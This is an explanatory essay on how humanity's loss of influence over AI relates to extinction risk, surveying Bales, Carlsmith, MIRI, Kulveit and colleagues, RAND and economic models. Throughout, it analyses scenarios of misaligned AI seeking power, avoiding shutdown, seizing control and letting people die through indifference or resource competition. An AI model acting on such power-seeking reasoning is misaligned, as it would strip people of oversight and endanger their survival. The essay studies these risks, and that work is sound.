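# How the loss of human influence over AI relates to the risk of human extinction

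## What losing influence means, and how it differs from dying out

Human beings lose influence when they no longer have a say in where civilisation goes, because artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or a few people who command them, make the important decisions. This could happen without human extinction, since a population can live comfortably under arrangements it cannot change. But the two outcomes may be connected, and in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) describes a link that runs in both directions. Loss of influence could make extinction more likely, because decisions would no longer rest with people who care whether humanity continues. Extinction would plausibly end human influence, because people who do not exist normally cannot shape anything.

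Bales gives this link one paragraph and then sets extinction aside, since his subject is power. He makes two claims there, and either could be true without the other. The first is that losing influence raises the risk of extinction, which is a claim about causes and likelihoods. The second is that extinction entails losing influence, which is mostly a claim about what influence is.

Recent progress in AI has made the subject less remote. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Researchers had already used AI to solve hundreds of other long-open problems since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* leaves open the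 possibility that such ability does not reach far beyond mathematics and coding. AI systems also make decisions, mostly narrow ones, in driving cars, trading stocks and operating military drones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems were not yet capable of operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but its evidence stopped in December 2025, before any of these proofs.

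### Three ways of losing power

Disempowerment, in the broad sense, is any serious loss of human power. Bales distinguishes three forms of it, based on different meanings of "power".

Bales calls the first form domination, which is illegitimate power over someone. One person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do things the other would not otherwise do. Such power is often harmless. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but with the players' consent and for their benefit, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, though he suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it. An AI system that forced people to work on its projects would dominate them, while one that hired them at a good wage might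 not. Some philosophers hold that the mere ability to control people is domination even if nobody uses it, but Bales concentrates on cases where the control is active.

Incapacitation concerns what people can do, especially whether they can build a decent life by finding food and shelter, forming friendships, and doing things they find meaningful. If AI systems acquired so much land and energy that people could no longer feed or house themselves, those people would be incapacitated even if no AI system ever gave them an order.

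Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. This is much wider than the ordinary sense of losing the vote, since it covers the loss of every process in which humans play a central part, from elections to the whims of a single dictator. In one of his examples, set in the distant future, people keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Nobody is coerced or goes hungry, yet humanity has a say in almost nothing that happens. Bales grants that some would refuse to call this disempowerment. He also treats disenfranchisement as a matter of degree, so a society can be partly disenfranchised.

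From here on, "losing influence" means disenfranchisement, the form that matters most for a comparison with extinction. Severe incapacitation is already close to extinction, because people who cannot get food die. Disenfranchisement does not in itself involve death, so the claim that it leads to extinction needs an argument.

If one dictator ran the world with the help of obedient AI systems, humanity as a whole would not have lost its influence in Bales's full sense, because a human would still be making the decisions. The other eight billion people might notice little difference between this and a full loss of human influence. It is therefore useful to have a separate term, partial disenfranchisement, for cases in which most people lose their influence while a small group keeps it.

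"Disempowerment" is also used on a much smaller scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies it to single conversations between a person and an AI assistant. In one example, someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest comes away, without noticing, with a value judgement that is not really their own. One such conversation is not a loss of human influence over society, though millions could conceivably add up to one. Evidence about individual users is therefore at best indirect evidence about humanity.

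### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Human extinction is the death of every human being, with none born afterwards. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out, and a population that could no longer have children would not be extinct until its last member died. The paper adds that people live scattered across the globe and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the people who survive the initial disaster, and collapsing governments or failed power grids are not enough to explain that.

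Existential catastrophe is a broader term than extinction. It means the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential, whether or not people survive. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) follows the philosopher Toby Ord and uses the term for, roughly, any event that drastically lowers the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. Extinction would normally qualify, and so would a collapse from which the survivors could never rebuild.

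Sienicki and Sienicki think a permanent loss of human influence can also be an existential catastrophe, even if people remain numerous and prosperous, provided that the loss is extensive enough and there is no realistic way to reverse it. Handing decisions to machines is not enough by their standard, since people delegate all the time and take decisions back when they are unhappy with the result. Carlsmith treats the claim that losing influence would be an existential catastrophe as a separate premise, which a reader can reject. Someone who expected AI systems to build a good future of their own would think that much less had been lost.

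A forecaster's probability of "existential catastrophe from AI" usually includes futures in which people survive but have no influence, so it can be much higher than the same forecaster's probability of extinction.

### The four combinations

Influence and survival can vary separately, at least on paper, which gives four cases.

| | People survive | People die out |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep their influence** | AI systems run power grids and hospitals, but governments can still replace them or change their instructions | *Disputed:* people draw up a plan for the future, and AI systems carry it out after the last person has died |
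| **People lose their influence** | People live well on Earth while AI systems decide what happens everywhere else | AI systems take the land and energy that people need, the last people die, and the machines carry on |

People might die out and still keep their influence. Bales mentions this case as a possible exception to his own claim, since humanity would in a sense still be directing events, but it is disputed whether the dead can really have influence.

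The table sorts futures by how they end, but doesn't show when people lose their influence. If human governments, with no AI involved, fought a war that killed everybody, people would have influence until the last day and none afterwards. If this war counts as a case of lost influence, then so does nearly every extinction, and the claim that losing influence raises the risk of extinction becomes true almost by definition. To be informative, the claim has to mean that people who lose their influence while they are still alive are more likely to die out than people who have kept theirs.

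### How people could lose their influence

The best-known route depends on misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its developers or users intended. Carlsmith distinguishes misalignment from ordinary failure. A trading program that misjudges a share price and loses money has the right goal but pursues it badly. A misaligned program may be very capable, but it does something its designers did not want. He compares ordinary failure to an employee giving a poor presentation, and misalignment to an employee stealing from the company.

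Many forms of misalignment would not threaten humanity's future. Carlsmith imagines a system that is supposed to supply electricity to two towns but, because of a flaw in its goals, supplies only one of them during certain storms. That could do real harm, but the system is not trying to gain or keep power. Systems that do try are a greater worry. Money, computing resources and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so a system that plans well and has the wrong goal has a reason to acquire them. An experiment by the AI company OpenAI gives a rudimentary example. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world and rewarded them only for hiding or finding, yet they learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place. The environment was very simple, and Carlsmith is unsure how much the players were planning.

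An AI takeover is a large-scale loss of human influence, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from people. Carlsmith divides the case for it into steps and assesses each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. First, it becomes possible to build AI systems that plan and that understand the uses of power. There are strong incentives to build them. Safe versions prove much harder to make than unsafe ones that look attractive enough to deploy. Some of the deployed systems then seek power, and their efforts add up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. The systems might be indifferent AI, which attaches no value, positive or negative, to whether people live, so a takeover doesn't require hatred of people.

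Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process in which people lose their influence step by step, without any seizure of power, as companies, governments and audiences turn to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. Workers lose their wages, and with them their influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The outcome could be mild, with people growing richer while their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero, or severe, with people unable to afford necessities in a booming economy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, argues that they rest on a shared assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stalled for decades, people would presumably keep many of the jobs and offices that give them influence.

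In the third route, a few people control AI and use it to take power from everyone else. This can happen without misalignment, since the AI systems may do exactly what their owners ask. The result is partial disenfranchisement, because some humans are still in charge. That matters for extinction because, unlike in the other two routes, whoever is in charge presumably has some interest in keeping at least one human alive. The routes can also combine, since a group that seized power with the help of AI might later lose control of it.

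### Putting the first claim in terms of probability

The claim that losing influence raises the risk of extinction compares two conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Write *E* for extinction, *L* for the case in which people lose their influence while still alive, and *K* for the case in which they keep it for as long as they live. Then *P*(*E* | *L*), read as "the probability of *E* given *L*", is the conditional risk of extinction once people have lost their influence. The claim requires that

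*P*(*E* | *L*) > *P*(*E* | *K*).

Some invented numbers may help. Picture 1,000 equally likely futures over some fixed period, say the next two centuries. People lose their influence in 200 of them and die out in 50 of those 200, so *P*(*E* | *L*) is 25%. They keep their influence in the other 800 and die out in 40, so *P*(*E* | *K*) is 5%. The overall probability of extinction combines the two:

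*P*(*E*) = (0.25 × 0.20) + (0.05 × 0.80) = 0.09, or 9%.

In this example, extinction is five times as likely if people lose influence as if they keep it, but people still survive in 150 of the 200 futures in which they lose it. Arguing that disempowered people would probably survive therefore does not refute the claim that losing influence makes extinction more likely. A refutation would have to show that losing influence does not raise the risk. Someone who thinks that humans are a danger to themselves, and that AI systems would manage things more safely, believes that it lowers the risk.

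The overall risk of 9% also depends on how likely people are to lose their influence. If that chance were 2% instead of 20%, with both conditional risks unchanged, the overall risk would fall to 5.4%, although losing influence would be just as dangerous as before. Two people who agree on both conditional risks can therefore still disagree widely about the overall risk.

A gap between the two conditional probabilities does not show what causes what. Sienicki and Sienicki give the same caution about their own, similar formulas. A reckless arms race might both put AI systems in charge and spread engineered diseases around the world. Extinction would then be more common in the futures where people had lost their influence, but restoring that influence might not save anyone. Saying that losing influence *raises* the risk means that the loss itself is part of the cause.

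The claim that extinction entails losing influence does not depend on such figures. If it is right, the probability that people have no influence after they die out is 1. A single case of a plan that outlives humanity and still counts as human influence would refute it.

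## The view that losing influence removes a protection against extinction

Bales briefly explains why losing influence could make extinction more likely. He regards many decision-makers' current concern for humanity's survival as a safeguard that would disappear if AI systems without that concern took over.

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. People who care about humanity's survival make many important decisions, and their concern sometimes stops a course of action that would otherwise kill everyone.
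2. After disenfranchisement, AI systems without that concern make those decisions.
3. Nothing equally protective takes its place.
4. Extinction is therefore more likely than it would have been if people had kept their influence.

The first premise goes slightly further than Bales's wording by requiring that concern affect decisions, since concern that never did so would not protect anyone. It does not require leaders to be wise or kind. An officer who refuses to pass on an order because he wants his children to live provides some protection, and so does a finance minister who won't pay for a weapon.

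Bales assumes the second premise without defending it, and he mentions several ways it could be false. For example, developers might control AI systems' goals well enough to ensure at least minimal respect for people, or training might give the systems firm rules against harming anyone. The premise also doesn't fit partial disenfranchisement, in which some humans are still in charge.

The main difficulty is the third premise, which Bales leaves unstated. An AI system that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive because they were useful, as a farmer with no affection for his cows still feeds them. It might also be better than human governments at avoiding wars and accidents. Bales acknowledges the point about usefulness, and replies only that a lack of more direct concern plausibly increases the risk. That seems right, but it is a judgement about what is likely, and it does not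 follow from the rest of the argument.

### A higher risk need not be a high one

A simple formula shows how much the argument establishes. Let *h* be the probability, over some period, that whoever is in charge has both the means and some reason to do a thing that would kill everyone. Let *s* be the probability that concern for human survival stops them. The risk of extinction by this route is

*h*(1 − *s*).

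Without the safeguard, *s* falls to zero and the risk becomes *h*. Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 0.9. If *h* is 0.1%, losing the safeguard raises the risk from 0.01% to 0.1%. If *h* is 90%, the risk rises from 9% to 90%. The risk becomes ten times as high in both cases, but extinction becomes likely only in the second.

Bales's argument is about *s*. The conclusion that disempowered people would probably die also requires an argument that *h* is large, and *h* may itself change when power passes to AI systems, since they would have different reasons for acting than human governments do.

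### Cause, stage or second effect

Losing influence and dying out could go together for different reasons. AI systems might run the world's industry for a century without harming anybody, and then adopt a process that slowly makes the air unbreathable. If people noticed and objected but could not get the process stopped, the loss of influence would be a cause of their extinction, because they would have lived if they still had a say. Sienicki and Sienicki divide a typical path to extinction into steps, and a loss of influence most plainly affects one of them, the failure of effective intervention.

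Alternatively, losing influence might be a step towards an outcome the AI was already heading for. A burglar who cuts the telephone line before breaking in makes it harder to call for help, but he was already dangerous. Similarly, a misaligned AI with a use for the whole planet would probably have to overpower people before it could clear them away. Restoring their influence in time would still save them, but most of the danger would come from that AI's aims. People who lost their influence in some other way, such as by gradually leaving more decisions to harmless software, would therefore not face the same high risk.

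Powerful AI might also cause the loss of human influence and human extinction separately. The arms race described earlier, for example, both put AI systems in charge and spread engineered diseases, and restoring people's influence would not cure those diseases.

Bales's safeguard argument is causal. Writers who expect AI to kill everyone mostly have cases like the burglar's in mind, and they discuss *h* at length.

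### How indifferent AI could kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are the best-known defenders of this stronger view. Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including science and war. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. They expect that a superintelligence would kill people in pursuit of other goals, not out of hatred, much as a chess program captures pieces to win the game and builders clear crabgrass from a construction site without having anything against it.

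MIRI describes three ways in which an AI's indifference could be fatal. One is that the AI could put the matter and energy in food, water, sunlight and human bodies to some other use. In a blog post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI would not have to choose between mining asteroids and using the Earth's resources. If it cared nothing for living things, it would use them for energy whenever they contained more than it took to extract. He adds that if the AI surrounded the sun with machinery to collect the light, the Earth would freeze even if the AI had no use for the people on it.

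A superintelligence might also kill people to stop them from creating a rival. People who have built one superintelligence could build a second with different goals, and the second might be a real competitor even if the people were not. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent this.

Construction could also change the environment as a side effect. MIRI imagines machinery that builds copies of itself, so that industry grows exponentially and its waste and heat make the planet uninhabitable within months. People would die because the AI did not slow this growth to protect them, even though nobody had decided that they should die.

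Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, disagreed with much of this in a comment under Soares's post. He finds pollution from rapid industrialisation a far more plausible cause of death than machinery around the sun. He also doubts that pure indifference is the main danger. He suggests that in a war between AI systems, a lead of a few days could decide who gets most of the resources, so each side might rush to strip the Earth even though AI systems as a whole would gain almost nothing from the rush. A fairly weak AI might kill people during a takeover because it had no other way to be sure of winning. An AI might also have a specific preference that left no room for people, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. These are still routes from lost influence to extinction, but they depend on conflict or on particular preferences, so they give less reason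 to treat death as the default.

The logic of indifference is easiest to see in an economic model. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an AI that has taken over and chooses how much to consume at each moment so as to maximise

∫ *e*<sup>−*ρt*</sup> *u*(*C*<sup>†</sup>(*t*)) *dt*, where *dK*/*dt* = *Y* − *C*<sup>†</sup> − *δK*.

*C*<sup>†</sup> is the AI's own consumption, which might be paperclips or anything else it values, and *u* measures how much it values a given amount. The factor *e*<sup>−*ρt*</sup> gives later consumption less weight. The second equation describes the stock of capital, *K*, which grows by the output, *Y*, left after consumption and wear, *δK*. Human consumption appears in neither equation. Feeding people would reduce what the AI could consume or invest, so it does best by spending nothing on them. People die, so their probability of survival is zero from the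 start.

The model is a good illustration because it contains no hostility, but it is not much use as a forecast because its assumptions determine the outcome. It assumes that the AI controls all output, that people cannot grow food outside its economy, and that the AI places no value on their lives. If the AI valued human survival even slightly, the result could be different, provided that sparing people took few resources.

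Another argument is that an AI that had taken power and no longer relied on human labour would have a use for the land people live on, a motive to stop them interfering, and no obvious reason to keep them alive. If so, disempowerment would most likely mean extinction, at least when a misaligned AI has seized power in pursuit of some other goal. But the argument may overlook a reason to keep people alive, and even a fairly weak one might be enough. Soares says that his post shows only what follows if AI is utterly indifferent to people, not whether it would be.

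### Why the AI's goals have to be very wide

An indifferent AI with very limited goals would not need the Earth's farmland. Bales therefore distinguishes broad goals, which extend over long periods and large scales, from narrow ones. A trading system has a narrow goal if its task is to advise, within the next minute, on whether to buy a particular share. It has a broad goal if its task is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. By Bales's definition, an AI with a narrow goal also won't seize control of civilisation just to make success very slightly more likely.

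Narrow goals in AI systems would not fully protect humans from extinction. Bales compares many AI systems, each taking few resources, to a plague of locusts. He also imagines systems with modest goals agreeing to seize control for the benefit of them all, though he thinks this requires strong assumptions about their power and coordination. The argument for expecting extinction is much simpler if at least one powerful AI has a goal it can never finish. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI will develop such goals, and finds the existing arguments speculative.

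Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI would almost certainly have at least one. In the online supplement to their book, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* starts from the difference between wanting oxygen and wanting to improve the world. A diver short of air will fight to reach the surface, but on land nobody hoards oxygen. Improving the world has no such stopping point. A person with both desires always has a use for more resources, because the sum of a desire that can be satisfied and one that cannot is itself impossible to satisfy. In symbols, let *r* be the resources an AI controls, and let it value them according to

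*U*(*r*) = min(*r*, 1) + 0.001 × log(1 + *r*).

The first term stops growing when *r* reaches 1. The second has a tiny weight but never stops growing, so the AI always prefers more. On this view, even an AI whose only goal was to paint one car red might spend extra resources on making sure that the car was red and on defending it against anyone who might repaint it.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that even an AI whose goals could be fully satisfied might kill people while pursuing them. If it needed only a few solar systems, it would still start on Earth, and it would have no reason to avoid harming the inhabitants. They also do not expect developers to solve the problem by making AI lazy. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also from the supplement, points out that a lazy person might well build a hard-working servant if given the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that training an AI to avoid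 excessive effort would produce a superficial habit that would disappear as the system became more capable. The prediction concerns machines that do not yet exist, and they support it mainly with general lessons from earlier research on the problem.

The formula shows that an AI would always have some use for more resources, but not what it would be willing to do to get them. If *U* also contained a large penalty for harming people, the small gain from the second term would not outweigh it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes a similar objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Thorstad argues that the usual case for AI takeover requires a claim far stronger than the observation that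 power is useful. This claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue things such as power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Slight misalignment, such as Thorstad's example of an AI that values green tea a little too highly, does not establish that an AI would disempower humanity. For that, an AI would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value some other goal so much that it outweighed that harm. The known experimental failures are much milder. In one, an AI trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

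Thorstad's objection applies more to the chance of a takeover than to what would happen after one. If misaligned AI has seized power from everyone, its goals were evidently wide enough and its scruples weak enough to allow it, so takeovers would select for the more dangerous kinds of AI. But an AI that sees nothing wrong with ruling people might still strongly object to killing them, as many human conquerors have. And if people lose their influence gradually, to systems that each do a limited job, there is no such selection for wide goals.

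### When people are neither useful nor a threat

Another objection is that an AI's reasons for controlling people depend on how capable it is. An AI might control people to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off. Bales points out that both motives apply only within a middle range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak AI could not overpower humanity, and a sufficiently advanced one would have little reason to control people because it could do any work better than they could and would have little to fear from them.

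It is unclear whether the zone exists. If AI improves fairly smoothly, some systems should pass through it. But Bales allows that any AI able to overpower humanity might already be too capable to need or fear people. The AI's control might also be temporary, ending once it no longer needed or feared people and left them alone.

Bales uses the zone to assess whether AI would dominate people, but the zone has different implications for extinction. A ruler has reason to control people who are useful and people who are a threat, but keeps the useful ones alive and may kill the dangerous ones. Inside the zone, these two considerations conflict, and human survival could depend on which was stronger. For example, an AI that still needed human technicians to repair its power stations might tolerate a lot of human resistance.

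Above the zone, people are no longer protected by being useful. They also stop being a target, unless Soares is right that they would remain dangerous because they could build a rival. The remaining threats are resource use and damage to the environment, which could harm people even if the AI had no interest in them. Bales notes that an AI far more competent than humanity might change the world dramatically, which would carry its own risks, and would have one less incentive to avoid harming people. Greater capability therefore weakens the argument that AI would enslave humanity but does little to weaken the argument that it might destroy humanity's habitat.

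*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, argues that people would live well alongside a very advanced AI only if it cared about them at least a little for their own sake. Some people hope that such an AI would keep humans for their art, their curiosity or some other quality it happened to value. Yudkowsky and Soares respond with the example of an AI that values symmetry. Human bodies are symmetrical, but the same atoms could form far more symmetrical objects, and a factory could produce symmetrical objects faster than people do. Even if the AI valued human symmetry in particular, it could clone the most symmetrical person and keep the copies in storage that used few resources.

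That seems a sound objection to plans that rely on some substitute for concern. It also limits the pessimistic case. If a little concern would be enough, the probability of extinction above the zone depends heavily on whether AI would have that much, which we can't determine from its intelligence alone.

### Whether people are too scattered to die out

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer describes how he and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could kill everyone, including the survivors of an initial disaster. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They tried to disprove this by looking for ways AI might exploit nuclear weapons, disease or climate change.

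Vermeer's team found that exploding all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. Even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Disease was more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, when a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people, but something else would have to kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable regions near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

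The team concluded that extinction would be very hard but not impossible to bring about. An AI would need to aim for extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while concealing its actions, and be able to keep operating without human support after society collapsed. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

These are strong reasons to doubt that an AI could kill everyone while people were still able to fight back. They are weaker once people have lost their influence, as the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) argues in reply. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. Taking control is much easier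 than killing everyone, and an AI that had taken control could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

The reply changes how much Vermeer's four requirements matter. An AI that already ran the world would control the physical systems, and it would not have to hide its actions because nobody could stop it. It would still need to be able to manage without people by the time they were gone. It would also need extinction as an objective to hunt down survivors, but perhaps not if people died as a by-product of its industry. Vermeer's claim that extinction could not be an accident covers the three threats his team studied, which did not include an AI expanding its industry across the planet for its own purposes.

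Being spread out protects people well against a sudden disaster, because some of them are always somewhere else, but it protects them less against a process that affects every region and never stops. If the human population fell by 1% a year, it would take about 1,400 years to go from eight billion to 5,000. No single year would look like a massacre, and a forecast that ended in 2100 would not include an extinction. If people still had influence, they would have centuries to notice the decline and reverse it. Without it, they could move or adapt, and small groups might survive where conditions stayed tolerable, but they couldn't remove the cause.

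Such a slow decline would require humans to remain without influence throughout, and over 1,400 years the AI systems in charge might be replaced, change their goals or break down. The example of Rotterdam is also less bleak than it first appears, because the occupiers wanted most of the Dutch population alive and working, and the Dutch regained their country within five years.

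## The view that people are safe only while they are needed

The safeguard Bales describes is decision-makers' concern for humanity's survival. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different one, which is that governments and companies look after people largely because they depend on them. A king who despises his subjects still needs them to grow grain, pay taxes and fight his wars. If AI met these needs instead, people could lose that protection even if no AI system had disobeyed an order or tried to seize power.

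The case consists of six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence these systems in two ways: through deliberate acts such as voting, and because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. As the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results can drift away from what people want.
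4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes.
6. If all the systems drifted in this way, people would become unable to command resources or affect events, and in the extreme they might be unable to keep themselves alive.

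Someone could accept the first five claims and still doubt the last part of the sixth, because people could have no influence over an economy without starving.

### Why being useful may matter more than having a vote

Kulveit and colleagues call voting, striking and boycotting forms of explicit influence. Implicit influence is the influence people have without trying. A café sells coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. Nobody between the coffee farm and the café has to care about the customer. Household spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, so what companies produce mostly follows what households will buy. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit influence matters more, and that people underrate it because they have never lived without it.

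States depend on people too. A government funded by its citizens' taxes gains by educating them, and one that needs soldiers takes a risk if it mistreats their families. Even a totalitarian state needs people to serve as police, and they may refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the risk of such disobedience. Citizens might still be able to vote, but their rulers would lose less by ignoring the results.

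The argument about culture is that ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could write, spread and act on ideas without people, an ideology hostile to people could thrive while its human followers died out.

Companies might bring this about without wanting to. A human expert takes years to train, but a company can copy an AI worker by buying more computing power. Students who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers more dependent on AI. The careers charity 80,000 Hours imagines a board of directors that overrules its AI systems and then sees the share price plummet because the AI had a far better strategy. The directors still have formal authority, but using it costs them money. *Who's in Charge?* adds that teams of people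 and AI systems could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work no longer reflected human values.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome, in which people are rich but marginal, "relative disempowerment". People might live on investments or state payments while most economic activity consisted of building computers and running calculations that no human understood or wanted. Kulveit and colleagues compare human culture's position in such a world to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America. These peoples remain marginal in the states where they live, even though modern tools have helped them make more elaborate art and share their knowledge more widely.

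"Absolute disempowerment" is the severe outcome in which people cannot afford necessities. AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. Producers might turn to more profitable customers and let the supply chains that people rely on decay. Some things would still be cheap, so a person who could not afford enough food might still have endless entertainment from AI characters.

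Relative poverty does not lead to absolute poverty by itself. If a household's income and the price of bread stay the same, it can buy as much bread as before, even if its share of world income falls to a thousandth of what it was. People become destitute only if the price of necessities rises faster than their incomes or they lose those incomes.

### What it costs to stay alive

A person who has to buy the necessities of life can afford them as long as

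*e* + *rk* + *t* ≥ *n*.

Here *e* is what the person earns from work in a year, *k* is their savings and other capital, *r* is the rate of return on that capital, *t* is what they receive from the state or charity, and *n* is the yearly cost of necessities. Automation threatens *e*, but losing *e* would by itself be fatal only to people whose other income falls short of *n*. AI companies' demand for land and energy could also raise *n*, so an income that is ample today might not be enough later.

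*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) cites a World Bank poverty line of $2.15 a day, or about $785 a year. This isn't a strict minimum for survival, since an estimated 73.5% of people in the Democratic Republic of Congo lived on less in 2024. Keeping all eight billion people at the line would cost about $6.3 trillion a year. That is 19% of the annual income of the United States, which is about $33 trillion according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. If AI made the US economy ten times as large while necessities cost the same, the share would fall to 1.9%.

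But the same $785 also shows how poor people could lose access to land. If a plot grows just enough food for one person, who has $785 a year to spend, the farmer who sells them that food can't pay more than $785 in rent, and in practice much less, because seed and transport also cost money. A computing company willing to pay $1,000 a year (an invented figure) to cover the plot with solar panels would get the land, even if it didn't want the person dead or know that they existed.

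Someone with a larger income could outbid the company. Norway's oil fund, for example, is worth over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and a 3% return on $300,000 would be $9,000 a year. Losing one plot would also hardly matter. People would starve in large numbers only if companies wanted so much farmland that the rest could not feed everyone too poor to outbid them.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how land could eventually become that scarce. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace human workers in every task. Suppose the economy's output is

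*Y* = *A* *L*<sup>*a*</sup> *K*<sup>*b*</sup> *W*<sup>*c*</sup>, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour by people and AI together, *K* is capital such as factories, and *W* is land, which is fixed in supply. In a competitive market the wage equals what one extra worker adds to output, which is *aY*/*L*. If *c* is 0.1 and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, output grows about 500-fold, but wages halve because a thousand times as many workers share the same land. Doubling *A* would restore them. The fixed supply of land therefore holds wages back only slightly while technology keeps improving, and Epoch AI thinks wages could well stay steady or rise for many years. It expects progress to slow eventually as technology approaches physical limits, after which wages would fall.

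The same equation is much grimmer about how much land a wage can rent. The rent on a unit of land is *cY*/*W*, so the wage divided by the rent is

(*aY*/*L*) ÷ (*cY*/*W*) = (*a*/*c*) × (*W*/*L*).

*A* cancels out, so with a thousand times as many workers, a day's wage rents a thousandth as much land, however good the technology is. People could still eat if technology raised the harvest per hectare enough to make up for this, or produced food without farmland.

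Wages used to have a floor because when pay fell too low, workers died, and the resulting shortage of labour pushed pay back up. With AGI, wages could settle at the cost of running an AI system, which might be less than the cost of a person's food. Epoch AI accepts the standard economic argument that people would still find paid work, because trade benefits both sides even when one side is better at everything, but it argues that the work might not pay enough to buy food. It estimated the chance of wages falling below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses about wages alone, and people with other income could survive on that.

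*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about wages. In its model, AI can do any job given enough computing power, and wages eventually depend on how much computing power it would take to replace the worker. Wages stay above zero and on average exceed their level before AGI, but labour's share of national income falls towards zero because computing power keeps growing and the human contribution doesn't. The two models differ mainly in what is scarce. Restrepo assumes that computing power can grow without limit and includes no fixed stock of land, so the model cannot show whether AI would price people out of food.

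### Living on savings or on the state

People who could not live on wages would need capital or payments from others. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that there would be plenty of money for both. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income from an automated economy goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition among such easily copied workers could push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them little to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the revenue to people. Davidson also suggests that the state could give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns, so their income would not depend on a new political decision every year.

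Davidson concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital now. Kulveit, replying in the comments, adds that property rights depend on a state that enforces them. A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf points out that workers who lose their savings can keep earning, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Owners might also fail to keep up with a fast-changing economy. Kulveit and colleagues use AI researcher Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

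People can also own something on paper without controlling it. Kulveit notes that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although the king has very little say in how the government uses them. Another commenter objects that British kings lost their power through rebellion and the threat of it, which looks more like a violent takeover than a quiet, gradual loss of influence. That objection to the example is fair, but it does not make people's savings any safer in a state that no longer needs those people.

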